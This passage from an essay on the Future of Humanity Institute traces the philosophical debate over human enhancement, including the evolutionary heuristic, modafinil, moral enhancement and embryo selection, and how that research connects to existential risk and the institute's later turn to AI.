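Another possible answer is value discordance, a mismatch between what helps genes spread and what people want. A drug that made people more compassionate could be an example. A compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared an enemy who later came back to attack, so natural selection could have worked against the trait, but people today may want more compassion anyway. Anyone who gives this answer has to identify the likely harm to survival or reproduction and judge it acceptable. If nobody can think of one, the enhancement may have a hidden harm, such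 as a serious side effect.

The remaining kind of answer is evolutionary restrictions, which are limits on what natural selection can produce. Selection cannot make diamond tooth enamel, because living cells lack the necessary chemistry. It can also get stuck at a local optimum. For example, people might be better off without an appendix, but selection cannot shrink it gradually because a smaller one is more prone to infection.

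Natural selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculated that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage would need 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. They described the mutation as recessive, but their figure fits a mutation that helps anyone with a single copy. A recessive mutation would spread much more slowly at first, which strengthens their point.

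### Modafinil as a test case

Suppose a healthy person takes modafinil to sleep less. If sleep only saved energy, changed trade-offs would be a good answer, since food is now plentiful in rich countries. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly. Bostrom and Roache noted that the brain consolidates memories during sleep, so a student who stays up to revise may remember less of the material.

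Value discordance does not help much either, because the student would not gladly accept a worse memory. Evolutionary restrictions do not help much, since natural selection could presumably have shortened sleep if that had been useful. Bostrom and Sandberg did not immediately endorse modafinil. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the chapter, renamed two of the answers but kept the caution about sleep.

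The evolutionary heuristic is more favorable to a drug for concentration. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) may be one such drug. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while an office worker needs to ignore distractions for hours. Changed trade-offs could therefore explain why evolution did not give people stronger concentration. That explanation would remove only one reason for doubt, but it would not show that the drug improves concentration in healthy people or that they can take it safely for years.

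The method also cannot show which intervention is best. For example, Bostrom and Sandberg listed several possible remedies for modern people's lack of exercise, including removing lifts, imitating the effects of exercise with drugs and making people more motivated. Choosing between them requires evidence about their effects.

Another weakness is that someone proposing an enhancement needs only a plausible account of the past, and such accounts are easy to invent and hard to test. One suggestion in the chapter is that ADHD may once have been a useful readiness to respond. An enthusiast for a drug can usually find a similar story. The method is therefore more reliable for raising doubts about an enhancement than for removing them.

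### Giftedness and the duty to enhance

*The Wisdom of Nature* is the last of 18 chapters in Bostrom and Savulescu's *Human Enhancement*, which is dated 2009. Ten chapters discuss enhancement in general and seven discuss particular kinds, such as sports doping and longer life. The papers came out of a 2004 conference. The philosopher Robert Streiffer, who reviewed the book in 2010, thought it struck a good balance between supporters and critics, and considered the exchange between Michael Sandel and the philosopher Frances Kamm one of its highlights.

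Sandel argued that people's talents are partly gifts and that enhancement expresses a "drive to mastery" that makes them forget this. People who know they owe much of their success to luck have reason to be humble and to feel solidarity with the less lucky. Sandel feared that enhancement would weaken those attitudes. It could also encourage parents to control their children's lives even more than some already do.

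Kamm asked whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement, and whether such a desire could make it wrong. A person may simply want a better memory, without wanting to master nature. Nor does a bad motive always make an act impermissible, since a vain surgeon may still be right to operate. Streiffer called Kamm's reply "absolutely devastating" and thought that none of Sandel's arguments survived it.

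Sandel's worry about solidarity could be right even if the objection about motives is correct, because enhancement might change how people think about success whatever their reasons for using it. Bostrom and Savulescu dismissed this as a speculative psychological effect, and joked that memory pills could carry a warning about "loss of openness to the unbidden", but a speculative effect may still be real. Bostrom and Sandberg gave the better reply that critics of in vitro fertilisation had predicted similar psychological harms that did not appear. However, that technique mainly helps people have a child, and choosing a child's talents could affect parents differently.

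The American philosopher Norman Daniels gave priority to treatments that preserve or restore normal functioning. John Harris, who judged both therapy and enhancement only by their consequences, rejected that priority in his chapter, *Enhancements Are a Moral Obligation*.

In practice the two views will often agree, because sick people usually have more to gain from treatment. They differ when a healthy person would benefit more than a sick one. Harris has the simpler principle for those cases, but his duty applies only where an enhancement does more good than harm. Daniels was among the contributors who doubted whether anyone could enhance such complex systems successfully and safely. It would have been hard to establish a duty to take drugs that improved a laboratory score by 10 or 20% and had unknown long-term effects.

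In his own chapter, Daniels argued that human nature belongs to a population, so changing it would require widespread changes in traits central to how people behave. Few proposed enhancements would do that. If Daniels is right, both the critics who fear the end of human nature and the transhumanists who look forward to it overestimate the technology.

Societies already restrict some decisions by people with severe cognitive impairments. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether enhanced people might be justified in restricting everyone else in the same way, if they became as far above today's average as that average is above such an impairment. He tentatively answered yes, at least in some circumstances. This is awkward for anyone who treats enhancement as a purely private choice, because people could lose rights without having changed.

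Streiffer found weaknesses on both sides. Critics often argued too broadly, invited obvious counterexamples and offered very little empirical evidence, even though many of their concerns were partly empirical. Supporters played down likely harms. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, answered the worry about inequality by saying that society could provide genetic enhancement to those at the bottom and restrict it for those at the top. Streiffer thought it naive to expect this in the politics of the time.

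### Whether enhancement is one moral category

In their introduction to *Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Savulescu questioned whether enhancement is a useful category. They argued that if modafinil is an enhancement, it is hard to see why tea is not. Notebooks help people remember, shoes help them walk, and learning to read physically changes the brain. If all of these count, the word covers almost all technology and education and cannot mark out a special moral problem.

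Anyone who opposes enhancement as such has to define it in a way that is not arbitrary, and then show that the definition marks a moral difference. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) gives an example of how difficult this is. Expressed in IQ points, curing a disease that has lowered one person's score from 130 to 115 is therapy, while raising a healthy person's score from 70 to 85 is enhancement, even though the second person ends up far below the first and may need the help more.

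Bostrom and Savulescu concluded that people should judge each enhancement separately, by what it improves, who can get it, what it costs and how it affects others. This is good advice, and it counts against a general campaign for enhancement as much as a general ban. They said it would make little sense to "pledge allegiance to such a flag".

The 2009 volume's final chapter suggests a practical reason to keep the distinction between therapy and enhancement. Repairing something broken is usually easier than improving something that works, so an enhancement may need stronger evidence before people use it, though this does not make enhancement wrong in itself.

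Bostrom and Savulescu wanted some later research to examine specific policies in detail and the rest to consider how enhancement might interact with large developments such as artificial intelligence, space colonisation and existential risk.

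## How enhancement research was connected to existential risk

Bostrom was writing about existential risk before FHI existed. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) set out the idea; it was first drafted in 2001 and appeared while he was at Yale. The idea therefore cannot have come from enhancement research at Oxford, but that research could still have influenced the institute's later work through shared values, strategy, methods or technology.

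### Lost potential

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is a personal risk because it affects one person, who can recover from it. Genocide is a local risk that its victims do not recover from. An existential risk affects all of humanity and would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered.

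Bostrom described four kinds of existential disaster. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumans appear but achieve only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

Three of the four definitions mention posthumans. To define the word, Bostrom cited *The Transhumanist FAQ*, of which he was the lead author. This documents the connection through values. If people stayed healthy, free and prosperous for a million years but never greatly exceeded their present abilities, even that would count as a crunch by Bostrom's definition.

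In practice, posthumanity had little effect on which dangers Bostrom thought most urgent. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs and said they should not dominate our thinking. His list of possible bangs began with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, followed by nuclear war, and also included badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses, all of which people could fear without wanting to become posthuman.

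Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning nearly the greatest feasible control over nature. This definition no longer requires people to change themselves, but a permanent halt to technological progress still counts as a disaster.

These values came from the transhumanism of the 1990s. Both the enhancement papers and the work on existential risk drew on them, so the shared values are not evidence that one line of research led to the other.

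### Would smarter people be safer?

Bostrom also connected enhancement to existential risk through "differential technological development", a strategy he proposed in 2002 of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He put intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because smarter people could deal better with many different threats. He conceded in a footnote that intelligence augmentation would also make evil people better at carrying out their plans.

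Bostrom and Ord cited that paper when they defended cognitive enhancement in 2006. They argued that greater intelligence could help protect people from natural hazards such as pandemics, and might reveal threats nobody yet understands. Even someone who cares only about avoiding risk might therefore want enhancement soon.

The best-known objection came from Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, who argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that doing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. In 2007 a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people, and hardly anyone has the chance to save 32 people as quickly. Science puts more powerful weapons within reach of small groups, and a large population is bound to include a few people who would use them. By speeding up science, cognitive enhancement would increase this danger until people could also be made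 more moral.

Persson and Savulescu thought this required biological moral enhancement, perhaps by strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, because education alone would probably not be enough. They admitted that such treatments were a long way off, but said that safe and effective ones should be compulsory.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, answered with the case of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner carrying 290 people. He added that vaccination programmes have saved millions of lives. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied more convincingly that a rescuer has to be present when lives are in danger, whereas almost any driver could drive into a crowd on any day. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

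Harris was more persuasive about where the danger comes from. Asteroids, new diseases and careless mistakes do not involve malice, so making people kinder would do little to prevent them. Every year of slower science would also mean deaths that new treatments could have prevented. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton pointed out that nobody could develop moral enhancement without the scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu feared.

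Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked for cognitive enhancement to stop. They had called faster science worse "in one respect" but left open whether it was worse overall. They accepted that cognitive enhancement might be needed to find moral enhancement in time, and asked why people could not have both.

Their argument is a possible answer to the reversal test, since raising and lowering intelligence could both be dangerous. Whether it succeeds depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from extra intelligence.

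Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 people would destroy civilisation if they could, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year. The total risk is about 7% a year. Moral enhancement that reformed 90% of them would cut the risk to about 0.7%, a large improvement even though some danger would remain. Cognitive enhancement would instead change each person's chance of success. The total risk would rise to about 13% if it doubled that chance, or fall to about 3.4% if it helped defenders enough to halve it.

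Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Defenders are far more numerous and can work together openly, but they have to succeed every time, and attackers can read what defenders publish. Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the worrying example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones. Their results soon appeared in a scientific journal.

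The best answer to Persson and Savulescu is Bostrom's own idea of differential technological development. Governments can already fund vaccines and disease monitoring and restrict access to the most dangerous materials. This is much easier than changing the character of billions of people, including the few who would be least willing to cooperate. Where such protections are weak, their objection is still a reason not to enhance intelligence as quickly as possible.

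It may also be hard to improve thinking and morality separately. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argued that Persson and Savulescu relied on doubtful assumptions in treating the two as distinct aims. Understanding an action's consequences better may help someone make a better moral decision, although a person can understand them perfectly and still want to do harm.

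Bostrom later gave more weight to the same danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagined do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. This closely resembles Persson and Savulescu's fear, but he did not necessarily get the idea from them.

### Bias and deep uncertainty

In studying both enhancement and existential risk, FHI researchers also had to judge events with little or no precedent, so they looked for biases and tested the structure of their arguments. In November 2006, four months after the reversal test appeared, the institute helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future. It later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. Sandberg says the online forum LessWrong grew out of it.

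The wider interest in bias predates the reversal test. In 2002 Bostrom described a "good-story bias". People see many films in which heroes defeat an invasion and almost none in which humanity suddenly dies out, so they may overestimate the chance of dramatic events and underestimate the chance of dull ones. He also warned that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to notice if it had died out.

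The same people worked on both subjects. Ord, co-author of the reversal test, joined Sandberg and Hillerbrand to study very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the planet. Their 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*, showed that the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake can be far greater than the risk it is meant to measure.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one such report in a thousand contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases averages one in ten thousand, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

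The shared staff and the blog are documented, but any influence of the enhancement papers on the risk papers has to be inferred. Both sets of papers more likely grew out of interests the researchers already had.

Bostrom and Ord saw the unknown consequences of greater intelligence as a reason to pursue it, since those consequences might include great benefits. But in his paper on existential risk, Bostrom stressed that trial and error is useless when the first error could leave no chance to try again. The two positions are consistent if people can try an enhancement on a few volunteers and stop when it goes wrong, but they conflict if the enhancement permanently changes a whole population, as Bostrom and Ord asked readers to imagine in the reversal test.

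### Brain emulation and embryo selection

The technical connection is clearest in whole brain emulation, which would run a mind as software by copying the functional structure of a particular brain. FHI held a workshop on it at St Hilda's College on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which set out what it would take to scan a brain, turn the scans into a model and run the model on a computer.

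The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the model must include. The roadmap estimated that a model of the brain's neurons and their signals would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Adding the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would raise this to about 10²², or 10,000 times as many.

Brain emulation could be both an enhancement and an existential risk. In 2002, before FHI was founded, Bostrom explained that an emulated mind would be easier to improve than a biological one, because its owner could run it faster or give it more computing power. The improved mind might then find ways to improve itself again. If one emulation pulled far ahead of everyone else, it might take control and impose its own preferences on the future, which Bostrom gave as an example of a shriek.

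Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered biological enhancement as one of several routes to an intellect far beyond the human level, along with AI and brain emulation. Bostrom thought biology could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, but that machines could eventually go much further. Smarter people might also speed up AI research, so enhancement could bring the danger from AI closer even as it helped people prepare for it.

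In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Bostrom and Carl Shulman, an FHI research associate, estimated how much parents could raise their child's expected IQ by choosing among IVF embryos. They assumed that genetic differences between a couple's embryos produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, half that of the general population. Choosing from more embryos increases the expected gain, but each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

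| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---:|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | under 130 |

The last two rows depend on a technique that does not yet exist for humans. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's stem cells, combine them to make new embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up.

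All these figures depend on scientists identifying the relevant genes accurately, which they could not do in 2014 and still cannot. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos with the predictors then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points, less than a quarter of Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

Companies have started selling the service anyway. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that the American start-up Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and promising a gain of more than six IQ points. In 2025 two other American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, publicly offered predictions of intelligence. The six-point gain is an average based on genetic predictions, and it will take years to compare those predictions with the children's test scores.

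Embryo selection is also slow. A child selected as an embryo in 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published, would still be at school in 2026. The technique was never likely to produce a generation of cleverer scientists in time to help with AI, though it may matter to families.

### The move to AI

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published an edited book on the same subject. AI was one of several topics at the conference, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In an informal survey there, the median participant put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. The participants were probably more worried about catastrophe than most people, but the figure helps explain why memory drugs had begun to seem less important.

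Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI got "out of hand" because the subject was deeper than expected, and it eventually became *Superintelligence*. An early manuscript circulated at the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, FHI's first conference specifically about AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company, gave a talk there. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety.

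Sandberg says the institute left enhancement because existential risk and AI seemed more urgent and likely to have a greater impact, and because positions in the academic debate on enhancement had become fairly fixed.

The first reason fits everything else the institute did at the time. The second is only partly convincing. The older argument about whether enhancement is acceptable at all may have become repetitive, but the field still had new questions. The dispute over moral enhancement was just beginning, and Harris, Fenton, and Persson and Savulescu were still arguing about it in 2010 and 2011. Sandberg later published with Uehiro Centre colleagues about drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love.

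Funding probably made the change easier, but this is an inference, since Sandberg does not list it among the reasons. The European grant had ended in 2008, and the Oxford Martin School later gave £1.2 million for research on future technologies between 2012 and 2014.

### Transhumanist and eugenic inheritance

Some critics think that existential risk studies took values as well as technical ideas from transhumanism. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at FHI, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticised the field's "techno-utopian approach". They argued that it combined transhumanism with utilitarian ethics and a strong concern for the distant future, values that most people do not share. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

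In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced transhumanism and several related movements, including longtermism, to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the effort to build advanced AI. Some historical evidence supports the link between transhumanism and eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

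The 2002 paper also offers some support for the charge. Under the heading "Dysgenic pressures", a minor part of the paper, Bostrom suggested that humanity might become less intelligent if intellectually talented people had fewer children, a standard fear of the eugenics movement. He then gave reasons not to worry about this. IQ scores had risen over the previous century, parents might soon be able to choose genes linked to intelligence, and evolution was too slow to matter before other changes overtook it. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s, which made the charge harder to dismiss as guilt by association.

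Transhumanists usually reply that eugenicists used state power to control who had children, whereas transhumanists want to leave the choice to parents. That difference is important, but it does not apply to every proposal in the enhancement debate. Persson and Savulescu wanted to make biological moral enhancement compulsory because they feared a catastrophe that could cause human extinction, though they proposed treating everyone rather than preventing some people from having children.

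A person can reject every transhumanist value and still want to prevent nuclear war or an engineered plague, because extinction is bad on many moral views. It would kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to prevent it even for people who care nothing about future generations. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord added that it would betray past generations, who built up what we have and trusted us to pass it on. Persson and Savulescu defined "Ultimate Harm" as an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, a definition that does not refer to posthumans.

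This reply defends the concern about extinction, but not the concern about lost potential. The difference would matter if the safest policy were a permanent ban on some powerful technology. Someone who mainly wants people to survive and live well could accept the ban. But the ban might be an existential disaster by Bostrom's 2002 definition, because it could prevent humanity from ever becoming posthuman. Cremer and Kemp are right that researchers should separate the two concerns, since many people who agree about the danger of extinction would disagree about that ban.
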